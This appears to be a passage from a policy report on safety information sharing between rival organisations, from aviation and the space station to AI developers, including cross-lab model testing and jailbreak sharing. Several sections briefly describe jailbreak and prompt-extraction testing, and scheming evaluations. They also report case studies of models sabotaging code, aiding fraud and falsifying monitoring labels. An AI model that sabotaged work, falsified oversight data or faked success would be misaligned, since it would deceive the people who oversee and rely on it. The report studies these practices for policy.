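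In the incentive model, this system works mainly by lowering c, the cost of sharing, because immunity protects the pilot and anonymity protects the airline. Anonymity depends less on rivals' restraint than a use restriction does, because an airline can't use a competitor's mistake in an advertisement if it doesn't know which competitor made it.

AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous than airlines. A report could come from any of 47 airlines, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed incident report might reveal which of them wrote it. An intermediary would have to remove more detail, making the report less useful, or wait to share it until similar reports had come in from several developers.

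The design has spread beyond aviation. In 2012 the US health department, with MITRE's help, launched a partnership in which government agencies and private insurers send data on suspected fraud to a trusted third party. MITRE presents it as a copy of ASIAS. But insurers that report fraud are exposing someone else's wrongdoing, which is much easier than admitting their own failures.

### How much of the improvement came from sharing?

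The risk of dying on a US domestic commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. MITRE (2021) credits newer aircraft, better air traffic management and regulation, along with programs such as CAST. It does not estimate how much each contributed. MITRE also runs ASIAS, so it has some interest in crediting data sharing.

ASIAS began in October 2007, so it covered little more than the last year of the period and cannot have caused most of the fall in risk. ASRS had been running for more than twenty years by 1998. It may have helped keep flying safe, but its existence alone does not explain why the risk fell so steeply after that date. CAST fits the period best, but newer aircraft were entering service in the same years.

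Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that a few crashes can change the rate considerably, so the 83% figure does not measure how many lives sharing saved. It is still reasonable to believe that sharing saved some, particularly given the two flights of 1974. An AI developer that promised a similar improvement from pooling incident reports would be claiming more than the aviation record supports.

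### Rolls-Royce leaves International Aero Engines

Rolls-Royce and its American competitor Pratt & Whitney founded International Aero Engines (IAE) in 1983 with German, Japanese and Italian partners. The consortium made the V2500, an engine for the Airbus A320 family. Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney kept competing to sell other engines, and in 2010 Rolls-Royce sued Pratt & Whitney's parent company over a patent on fan blades.

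In October 2011 Rolls-Royce agreed to sell its share of IAE to Pratt & Whitney for $1.5 billion, and it left IAE the following June. Thousands of IAE engines were in service, and airlines would need parts and advice for decades. Rolls-Royce therefore agreed to keep making the high-pressure compressors, fan blades and disks, to provide engineering support, and to assemble half of the new engines. Pratt & Whitney agreed to pay Rolls-Royce for each hour that the existing engines flew over the next 15 years.

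The hourly payment gave Rolls-Royce a reason to keep helping its former partner. Rolls-Royce would lose income if a defect grounded the engines, so it would benefit from warning the partner. In the incentive model, the payment raised s, the sender's own benefit from sharing.

Aviation law also kept the main safety duties in place. The V2500's type certificate, a regulator's approval of its design, belonged to IAE itself, so it stayed with IAE when a shareholder left. Under section 21.3 of the US aviation regulations, the holder must report certain failures and defects, including engine failures, to the FAA, normally within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. European rules allow up to 72 hours. The holder must also give the engine's owners instructions for keeping it airworthy and make changes to those instructions available.

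These duties fell on IAE, not on Rolls-Royce as a former partner. But Rolls-Royce was still a supplier, and US rules now require a manufacturer to have a process for suppliers to report parts they later find to be faulty. The rules therefore cover a former partner as long as it keeps making parts. If Rolls-Royce had stopped supplying IAE, its duty to pass on what its engineers knew would have depended mainly on the contract.

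The case is only modest evidence about hostile splits, because the exit was friendly. On the day they announced the sale, the two companies announced plans to develop a new engine together, though they dropped those plans in 2013. They also did not publish the full support contract, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly Rolls-Royce had to report a suspected defect or whether it ever reported one late.

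A jointly built AI model would raise the same problem if one developer left. Someone would still have to receive incident reports, investigate them and tell customers about fixes. Without a type certificate to establish which company is responsible, the partners would have to decide that themselves, preferably before either wanted to leave.

### NASA and Roscosmos after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a better test of whether sharing survives hostility. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine, but NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, kept running the International Space Station together. The station is close to the case where the incentive model predicts that even enemies will share, because both agencies' crews breathe the same air.

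The agencies also need each other to operate the station. At least one person from each country must be aboard to run its two connected segments. In 2022 the agencies agreed to exchange seats without payment, so that Americans would continue to fly on Russian Soyuz spacecraft and Russians would fly on American ones. If a fault grounded one country's spacecraft, the other's could still carry crew from both countries. In July 2026 the agencies extended the exchange until the station's planned retirement in 2030, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

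An accident soon tested this cooperation. In December 2022 a Soyuz docked at the station lost its coolant, which made it risky for its crew, two Russians and the American Frank Rubio, to return in it. NASA and Roscosmos studied images of the damage taken by a camera on the station's robotic arm. Roscosmos concluded that a meteoroid had made a hole less than a millimeter wide, and NASA agreed. NASA moved Rubio's seat liner to an American capsule in case of an emergency, and Roscosmos sent up an empty Soyuz as a replacement in February 2023. The three men spent just over a year in orbit instead of six months.

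The agencies have found it much harder to agree about the air leaks in PrK, a tunnel that connects Russia's Zvezda module to a docking port for cargo ships. Crews first detected a leak there in September 2019, more than two years before the invasion.

A joint US–Russian safety commission met in Moscow in September 2024, its first meeting in person since the Covid pandemic. *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS* describes the two sides' disagreement about a leaking tunnel on the International Space Station. Russian engineers thought that tiny vibrations had probably fatigued the metal and that operations could safely continue. NASA suspected a combination of causes, including mechanical stress and the material's properties, and feared that the tunnel could fail catastrophically. Bob Cabana, who led the American side, said of the Russian view that "they can't prove that to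 our satisfaction", and admitted that NASA could not prove its own view to the Russians.

The two agencies did agree on a precaution that required neither to change its view of the cracks. Whenever cosmonauts open the tunnel, the crew closes the hatch between the Russian and American segments, and the astronauts stay on the American side. Mike Barratt, an astronaut who had lived with the arrangement, said it was not comfortable but was the best agreement the experts on both sides could reach.

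NASA and Roscosmos kept sharing technical information during the dispute. At an April 2025 meeting covered in Aviation Week's *Space Ops*, a member of NASA's safety panel described joint testing and "collaborative technical meetings". In July 2025, according to TASS, Sergey Krikalyov of Roscosmos told reporters that a leak Russian officials had thought fixed was continuing, though more slowly.

By spring 2026 the engineers had narrowed the possible causes to two: fatigue from pump vibration, or cracking caused partly by the material's environment. They still disagreed about how dangerous the cracks were. ISS Tracker's *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks* also reports that the agencies had signed a protocol in August 2025 to keep the tunnel at lower pressure when not in use, but had not always followed it. NASA knew of the lapses but had no authority over Roscosmos,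 so sharing data could help NASA detect a breach but not enforce the protocol.

The disagreement became urgent in June 2026. An unnamed NASA official told Reuters that the leak had doubled from about one pound of air a day to two (*Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station*, Reuters via South China Morning Post, 2026). Roscosmos planned to cut a bracket to reach a suspected crack. NASA thought this could put the structure at greater risk, so it ordered five of the seven crew members, including one Russian, into an American capsule in case they had to leave. Roscosmos then paused the work to take more measurements, and the five returned after about two hours. Roscosmos maintained there was no threat to the crew.

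*Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026) gives both agencies' accounts of the day but does not establish why Roscosmos changed its plan. NASA supported the pause, but its objections may not have caused it. NASA did at least know about the procedure early enough to protect its crew. If Roscosmos had stopped sharing information, it might have begun cutting before telling NASA.

Later that month Susan Helms, who chairs NASA's safety panel, called the leaks "one of the most significant safety risks of the program" (*ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next*). In August Dana Weigel, a NASA manager, announced that no leaks had appeared since Roscosmos applied patches (Dexter, 2026, *Российский модуль МКС больше не теряет воздух*). But NASA had also told Congress in March that the leaks had stopped, and they returned within about ten weeks. The patches also don't settle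 the dispute over how dangerous the cracks are.

This argument has possible causes besides the war. Engineers in friendly countries also disagree about cracks, and the agencies have different interests. Roscosmos needs the port for its cargo ships, while NASA is accountable for its astronauts' lives. The hostility between their governments may have made each side slower to accept the other's analysis, but none of these accounts shows that it did.

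Two AI developers could similarly exchange full evaluation results and still disagree about whether a model was dangerous. As well as sharing data, they could agree on precautions in advance, such as suspending a connection between their systems whenever either suspected a serious flaw. As with the hatch, they would not have to agree on the cause first.

### What Boeing left out

Boeing's 737 MAX is the strongest counter-evidence from aviation. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had kept important information from airlines, pilots and the FAA, even though it was on good terms with all of them.

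The MAX's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS for rare high-speed conditions but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far.

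In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group then left MCAS out of its final report, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. A jury later acquitted one of the two men of fraud.

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences between the 737 MAX and earlier 737s small. It was competing with Airbus's A320neo, and airlines would save money if their pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training.

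Boeing was also slow to disclose a second problem. In 2017 its engineers found that a warning light meant to show when the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes. The company planned to fix it in a later software update and did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

The 2018 Indonesian crash also followed a near miss. The day before, a different crew had the same fault on the same plane but managed to land. Indonesian investigators found that these pilots had not fully recorded what happened, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious it was. The information was lost between crews at the same airline, whereas in 1974 United's warning did not reach other airlines.

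ASRS could not have made up for what Boeing withheld. Pilots can report only what they notice, and those who had never heard of MCAS could describe a plane pitching down but not the software that caused it. One American captain used ASRS to complain that the MAX's manual was badly inadequate, but only in November 2018, after the first plane had crashed.

The FAA also did not use all the information it had. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and did not ground it until three days after the second crash.

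The change to MCAS has a close parallel in AI. A developer might let a rival or an outside tester evaluate a model, then give the model new tools or wider permissions without telling the evaluator. The evaluation would still be accurate for the version tested, but it could mislead anyone who relied on it to judge the version customers were using. To be useful, a cross-evaluation agreement would need to cover later changes to the model as well as the original test.

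### What AI developers lack

Aviation and spaceflight have had three supports for sharing that AI developers mostly lack.

| Case | Common accident investigator | Certifying authority | Physical interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Yes | Yes | Some: they share airspace and airports |
| Rolls-Royce and IAE | Yes | Yes | Strong: Rolls-Royce parts stayed in the engines |
| NASA and Roscosmos | No, only a joint advisory commission | None over both agencies | Very strong: their crews share a station |
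| Boeing and its customers | Yes | Yes, but it relied on Boeing's information | Strong: airlines flew Boeing's planes |
| AI developers | No | None with the FAA's power over designs | Usually weak |

Accident investigators can publish information that the company involved would rather keep quiet. International rules normally put the country where a plane crashed in charge of the investigation and entitle the countries that designed and built the plane to take part. Investigators read the flight recorders and publish their findings, so Airbus can learn from a Boeing crash without Boeing's cooperation. AI developers usually hold the records of their own incidents and decide what to release, as they did after the breaches during Irregular's tests.

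A certifying authority can attach duties to a product that outlast a partnership, as they did for the V2500. It can also ground a plane, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to answer its questions. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan might eventually do some of this work, but even an established authority can fail if it relies on a company's description of its own product, as happened with the 737 MAX.

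Physical interdependence is the hardest of these to create. Roscosmos cannot endanger the station without endangering its own cosmonauts, but Anthropic could cut off OpenAI's access to Claude without risking its own systems. Some AI developers, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, do sell the same models, so a flaw could hurt both. Developers with separate models have less to lose by staying silent about flaws, so they would have a greater need for an investigator or regulator.

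## What happened to mutual testing and joint review when AI partners fell out?

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models, less than four weeks after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. They do not seem to have repeated the tests. In 2026 they negotiated a binding agreement to test each other's models again, then abandoned it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to review models before release, but Microsoft reportedly bypassed it while the two companies were still close allies. These two cases involve AI directly, unlike the evidence from chips, drugs and aerospace, but they are small and much of what happened remains private.

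### The tests of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's leading public models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The two Claude models can reason, meaning they can work through a problem in writing before answering, and so can o3 and o4-mini.

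OpenAI (2025) reports that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. A filter that blocks a dangerous question before it reaches the model would be an example. The models kept their own training to refuse such questions, which the testers wanted to measure. OpenAI accessed Claude through a public API, the kind of connection paying customers use.

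OpenAI's tests covered four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a developer's instructions above a user's | Hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it; replayed conversations designed to make models break their instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all kept the password every time; the Claude models did slightly better than o3 in the conversations |
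| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers) | Asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, mostly because of grading errors |
| Avoiding hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | Asked factual questions without letting the models search the web | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors |
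| Avoiding scheming (deceiving people to reach a goal) | Ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

The jailbreak test shows how much depends on the tester's good faith, since a company that only wanted to embarrass its rival could have published the automated grader's scores without checking them. The grader rated how harmful each answer was, and the main score was based on the worst tenth of the attempts. OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent failures and found that the grader had made mistakes. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against families and disabled people. Opus 4 replied with lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader counted this as a failure. Such mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude, and OpenAI concluded that they explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's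 reasoning models.

The hallucination results are harder to judge. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, and another answers all 100 and gets 50 right, both are right half the time they answer, but the second gives 50 wrong answers and the first only 15. OpenAI found a similar pattern in one of its two hallucination tests, where o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. OpenAI thought refusing was better than answering wrongly, but also that Claude's many refusals made it less useful.

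Anthropic also acknowledged its rival's strengths. It found o3 better aligned (more likely to behave as its developers intend) than its own Opus 4 in most respects, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse, particularly when a simulated user wanted help with something harmful. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that they were more willing than o3 to cooperate with abuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. IBTimes UK lists terror planning and bomb recipes among the other findings. Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned.

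The comparison was uneven because OpenAI knew its own models better and had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in them, so the tests could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. The tests also put models in deliberately difficult situations, so OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as estimates of how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

By OpenAI's account, the exercise mostly confirmed what it already knew. Anthropic's findings "generally align" with problems OpenAI was working on, though some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, were less familiar. In the incentive model, this means the value of a rival's information (b) was positive but perhaps modest. But companies have a reason to say they had already spotted their own faults, so OpenAI's account may understate that value.

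The cost of sharing, c, was probably low too. Both companies tested only models that were already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out. OpenAI could therefore admit faults in older models in its report and say that GPT-5 had improved on sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), hallucination and misuse. Publishing a rival's findings about an unreleased product would have tested their cooperation much more.

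### The cut-off of August 2025

WIRED reported on August 1 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The companies' public statements were about different activities. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service", Crouse reports. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, answered that evaluating other companies' AI systems was "industry standard", in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

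Both statements could be accurate, since some OpenAI employees may have used Claude to help build or test a competing product while others used it to compare safety. WIRED's sources described both kinds of comparison, and neither company published records showing how much Claude was used for each purpose.

The exception Nulty promised OpenAI covers both benchmarking and safety evaluations. Benchmarking means measuring models on standard tasks, which companies do to compare their products as well as to study safety. Read literally, the exception would therefore allow much of what OpenAI said it had been doing. Anthropic would have to decide where benchmarking ended and prohibited product development began, and it did not explain in its statement how it would do so.

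The promise may also have been narrower than the earlier arrangement. The summer tests needed relaxed safeguards as well as API access, but Nulty mentioned only access. With the usual filters in place, a tester asking about bombs might mostly be testing the filters and learn little about the model behind them.

It is unclear whether Anthropic honored the exception, because the public statements of August 2025 do not cover whether OpenAI asked for access afterwards or how Anthropic replied.

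OpenAI did not retaliate immediately. Wong said that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, and called the cut-off "disappointing" for that reason. Under the incentive model, one lab's withdrawal ends all sharing, but OpenAI kept its models open, at least for a time. This made commercial sense, because a company that sells API access to the public gains little by turning away one customer, and a determined competitor might get access some other way.

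The two companies published their results on August 27 despite the cut-off. OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers and described ways to make "future iterations even easier". This is the best evidence that a safety project can survive a commercial dispute. But the testing had ended in early July, so publication required no further access. Each company also held findings about the other, and withdrawing from the joint publication would have looked bad for the company that withdrew.

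### Testing after the cut-off

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no second joint exercise with OpenAI up to July 2026. The companies may have run another privately or published it elsewhere, but both had promoted the first as a model for the industry, so they would have had good reason to announce another.

Anthropic kept testing other companies' models on its own. In October 2025 it announced a study that used more than 300,000 queries to test how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI handled conflicts between values. In July 2026 it published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers.

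One-sided testing like this preserves part of what mutual testing provides, since Anthropic can publish a flaw it finds in a rival's model and the rival can read about it. But the rival has not agreed to relax its safeguards for the tests, help interpret odd results or reply to the findings, and it may learn of the flaw at the same time as everyone else. The 2025 exercise also gave each company's researchers a reason to talk to their counterparts, which is harder to replace than the test scores.

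Relations between the companies' leaders then got worse. They quarreled publicly over advertising and the Pentagon in early 2026, and in June a Reuters feature published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), still described a "bitter battle". Yet in the same year the companies and their lawyers discussed a more formal version of mutual testing. According to The Information, they did so before the cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models, which became public in July.

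The proposed agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have given the other API access to its commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary by 华尔街见闻 of The Information's report, describes these terms. The contract would have improved on the 2025 arrangement because neither company could have ended access merely by changing its mind.

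The terms also show what each side feared. A ban on keeping data makes distillation harder, because distillation requires a large store of a rival's answers. Excluding unreleased models from the tests protects commercial secrets. In the incentive model, both terms lower c, but the second also lowers b, because testers could warn about a dangerous model only after customers had started using it.

The companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to a news podcast quoted in Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. No public evidence shows that the feud was the cause, though it is an obvious possible explanation. Negotiations between lawyers can also fail over more routine matters.

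Ehsan, who writes for investors, guesses at the obstacles. A test shows a rival where a model breaks, which does immediate commercial harm, whereas the safety benefit is spread across society. Liability may have been another obstacle. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said that a lab's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag.

Musk's point doesn't apply well to this agreement. The deal excluded unreleased models, so no lab would have received a warning under it before a launch. A lab could still have faced awkward questions for keeping a model on sale after a warning. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted that risk in 2025, when they published the faults they found in each other's models, where lawyers could read them. Liability did not stop them then, though it may have worried them more by 2026, after the stakes had grown.

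By September 2026 the mood had changed again. Dario Amodei published an essay urging limits on the development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman quickly embraced it. Three days after the essay, Lehane gave a briefing about several weeks of joint safety work. Claims Journal reports that Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment, so this was OpenAI's account alone.

If the several weeks began in August, the cooperation followed the cybersecurity incidents of July. Shared danger and public alarm may have done more to bring the companies together than any promise made in 2025. This would fit the incentive model, in which labs that still distrust each other can resume sharing when s, the benefit of preventing a rival's accident, rises. It may also be that the companies' safety staff had never stopped talking, and that Lehane was describing old contacts in a more formal setting.

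### Microsoft and OpenAI's safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a more ambitious arrangement on paper. They set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold would need a review before its first release or before a "downstream deployment", such as Microsoft adding it to a product. The review included a search for capabilities that nobody had noticed. Microsoft reported that the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

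This board was supposed to act before a model was released to the public, whereas the OpenAI–Anthropic tests took place after release. Both partners also had a direct interest in the result, because Microsoft would sell OpenAI's technology under its own name.

Yet Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. Madhyamam Online, summarizing an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

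According to the summary, Microsoft also did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI advising against the test, unless the advice came from lower-level staff who did not report it to their leaders. If so, one partner could ignore the joint process, and the other partner's leaders might not find out.

Microsoft's explanations changed. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". It later told *The New York Times* that the tests in question had not involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. The statement to Semafor may have been true of the early tests and still have misled readers about the later ones.

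OpenAI may have avoided a safety review as well. Its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified under oath in May 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Dupré calls it an internal board, so Murati may not have meant the joint one. The subject came up because she was testifying in a lawsuit that Musk, a competitor, had brought against OpenAI.

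The India test happened when the alliance was at its closest, so a falling-out cannot explain it. Microsoft wanted to improve a product, the review was an obstacle, and the board apparently could not stop the test. The drug industry's rules work differently because a regulator can punish a company that ignores them. A review that depends on the consent of the company under review may fail even when the partners are on good terms.

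### What the new contract terms say about safety

Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their alliance twice. Their original agreement gave Microsoft no rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board could decide when the company had built it. An amendment in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to confirm that decision. It also extended Microsoft's license to 2032 and expanded it to cover models built after AGI. A second amendment in April 2026 ended the license's exclusivity and removed the AGI clause.

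The announced terms are much more specific about money and rights than about safety. In October the companies promised appropriate safety guardrails for Microsoft's use of models built after AGI, but did not define them. The panel's job was to settle a commercial question, although judging how capable a model was could have drawn attention to the model's dangers. Without the AGI clause, the panel presumably has nothing left to decide.

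Neither announcement seems to mention the Deployment Safety Board, and it is unclear whether the board still exists. The full contract may preserve it, or the companies may have replaced it with separate reviews. Microsoft will be able to use OpenAI's models for years either way, so the reason for a joint review remains.

A board with only Microsoft and OpenAI on it is less adequate now that their exclusivity has ended. OpenAI can license its models to Microsoft's competitors, and the board would have no authority over how those companies deploy them. OpenAI also has no obvious right to review Microsoft's own models. But Microsoft still owns part of OpenAI (about 27%, according to Ehsan), so an accident with an OpenAI model would hurt Microsoft as an investor even if it happened on another company's service.

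### Is a promised safety exception worth much?

These events can be read as evidence that safety work survives commercial conflict because the people doing it find ways to continue. Anthropic still allowed safety testing when it cut off OpenAI's access, and the two companies published their findings on schedule. They later negotiated a contract in the year of their worst public quarrel. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their commercial terms twice without any public dispute about safety.

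The exception can be read more skeptically, because Anthropic alone granted it, defined it and could withdraw it. OpenAI had no contract to enforce and nobody to appeal to. The exception would also be hard to police fairly, because testing a model for safety and studying it as a competitor require the same access and often involve the same questions.

Anthropic could not tell from a list of queries whether OpenAI was testing for safety or studying a competitor's product, because the same test could serve both purposes. One of OpenAI's scheming tasks required a model to write a program that sorts a million numbers in under a thousandth of a second, which was impossible. A safety researcher would check whether the model admitted this or pretended to have succeeded, but a product team could use the same answer to see how well the model writes code. OpenAI also found that Sonnet 4 refused 81%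 of questions about music but only 33% of those about history. These rates show how cautious the model is, and a competitor could also use them to see where customers might be dissatisfied.

AI developers worry about what testers might reveal even when the testers are not competitors. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A company that is wary of an independent evaluator will probably be warier of a rival. But a developer can restrict publication and still allow testing, and an evaluator that cannot publish may still be able to warn the developer privately.

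The evidence on access favors the skeptical reading, since there is no documented case of OpenAI using the exception and the effort to replace it with a contract failed. Willingness to cooperate did return at least twice after serious quarrels, which supports the hopeful reading. That willingness is useful, but it doesn't help a lab that needs to test a rival's model before relations improve.

The best evidence of whether the exception was real would be records of what OpenAI requested after August 2025 and how Anthropic responded. If OpenAI asked to test new Claude models and Anthropic agreed promptly, with safeguards relaxed as before, the exception was real. If Anthropic refused, delayed or offered only ordinary access, the exception was weak. If OpenAI never asked, the exception remains untested. Outsiders might not be able to tell these cases apart, because none of them necessarily leads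 to a publication.

The timing of any access would matter too. The aerospace engineers von Hippel studied stopped trading know-how when a big contract was near, and a lab has the most to fear from a rival's tests just before a major launch. An exception that held during those weeks, or after a very damaging result, would deserve more confidence than one that held in a quiet month. The 2025 results were easier for both companies to publish because each could report that the other's models had done well on something.

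The drafts of the abandoned contract could also help. If they show that the negotiators failed to agree on who would decide whether a test was for safety, they would directly support the skeptical reading. If the talks failed over cost or staff time, that would be little evidence for either reading. For Microsoft and OpenAI, it would help to know when the board last held a review, whether it has examined any model since April 2026, and whether it has ever stopped a release that one of the partners wanted.

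## What do competing AI developers tell one another about threats, flaws and incidents?

Competing AI developers tell one another about attackers and weaknesses in AI models, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and they kept doing so during the feuds of 2026. There is much less evidence that they privately warn one another about their own accidents. When AI agents entered outside companies' systems in 2026, rivals seem to have found out mostly from public posts, the press and a testing company that several of them used. Much of this evidence comes from the developers themselves or from the Forum, which they support.

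### The agreement of March 2025

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed its information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover and what legal protection they needed. It had also run some early trials. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies.

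The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to access a model without authorization or to manipulate it, including information about likely attackers and their methods. The third is capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

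The agreement also restricts how recipients can use shared information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, nearly all explicitly limited to safety or security. For each use, the table gives an invented example of what OpenAI could do if Google sent it a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

| Permitted use | What OpenAI might do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Add the people who use it to its profiles of attackers |
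| Safe development of models | Train its models to refuse similar prompts |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone succeeds with it |
| Model evaluations | Add it to its safety tests |
| Safeguards | Build a filter that blocks it |
| Safety research | Study why it works |
| Safety guidance | Update its internal policies |
| Monitoring and detection | Watch for users who try it |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own systems for the same weakness |

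The use restriction would stop OpenAI from advertising the jailbreak as a weakness of Google's models, but it is harder to limit how a company uses a warning about a capability. If Anthropic reported that its next model was much better at finding software flaws, Microsoft could use the warning to improve its safety tests. Microsoft's staff would also learn how far ahead Anthropic was, and they could hardly forget that when planning their own next model. In the incentive model, the restriction therefore lowers c, the cost of sharing, but doesn't remove it.

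In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but did not describe them.

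The Frontier Model Forum has not published how much its members share, how quickly, or which of them contribute. The agreement is voluntary, so a company could share no jailbreaks and remain a signatory. The Forum's *Publications* page, whose latest entry dates from July 31, 2026, does not list the agreement's text.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell what happens to a member that misuses information, whether the others can exclude it, or whether a company that leaves must still protect what it received. These terms would matter most if members fell out. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called the arrangement a "side agreement" in testimony to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This may mean that a company could withdraw from it and stay in the Forum, but outsiders would need to see the agreement to be sure.

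### Who is outside the Forum

According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any startup or smaller developer belongs to the Forum. Anthropic and OpenAI were both members when they quarreled in 2026, but Musk's companies were not members when OpenAI moved to end the Cursor contract. The agreement therefore does not cover one of the industry's most bitter feuds.

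In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing information with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Smaller developers may struggle to arrange their own exchanges because they have fewer lawyers to check whether an exchange is legal.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that many independent researchers who discover a flaw either do not report it or tell only one developer, although it may affect several. The paper proposes a coordination center that would pass each report to every affected company. Without one, a researcher who told only Google about a flaw would be relying on Google to tell everyone else. Google could reach the other five members through the Forum, but it would have to contact SpaceXAI or a startup some other way.

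In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can download could power a program that spreads from device to device and adapts as it goes, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The developer of such a model usually has no records of what people do with it on their own computers, so the developer may have no incident to report.

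*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a separate exchange in August 2026. A second exchange could reach companies that the Forum does not, but a warning sent to one would reach the other only if someone passed it on.

### Distillation as a test case

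The response to distillation is the best-documented case of rival AI developers working together against a threat. In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published evidence or complaints about companies distilling their models without permission. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief that month, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). "Adversarial" here means that the distillation breaks the developer's terms of service, unlike the legitimate distillation many companies do, for example to make smaller versions of their own models.

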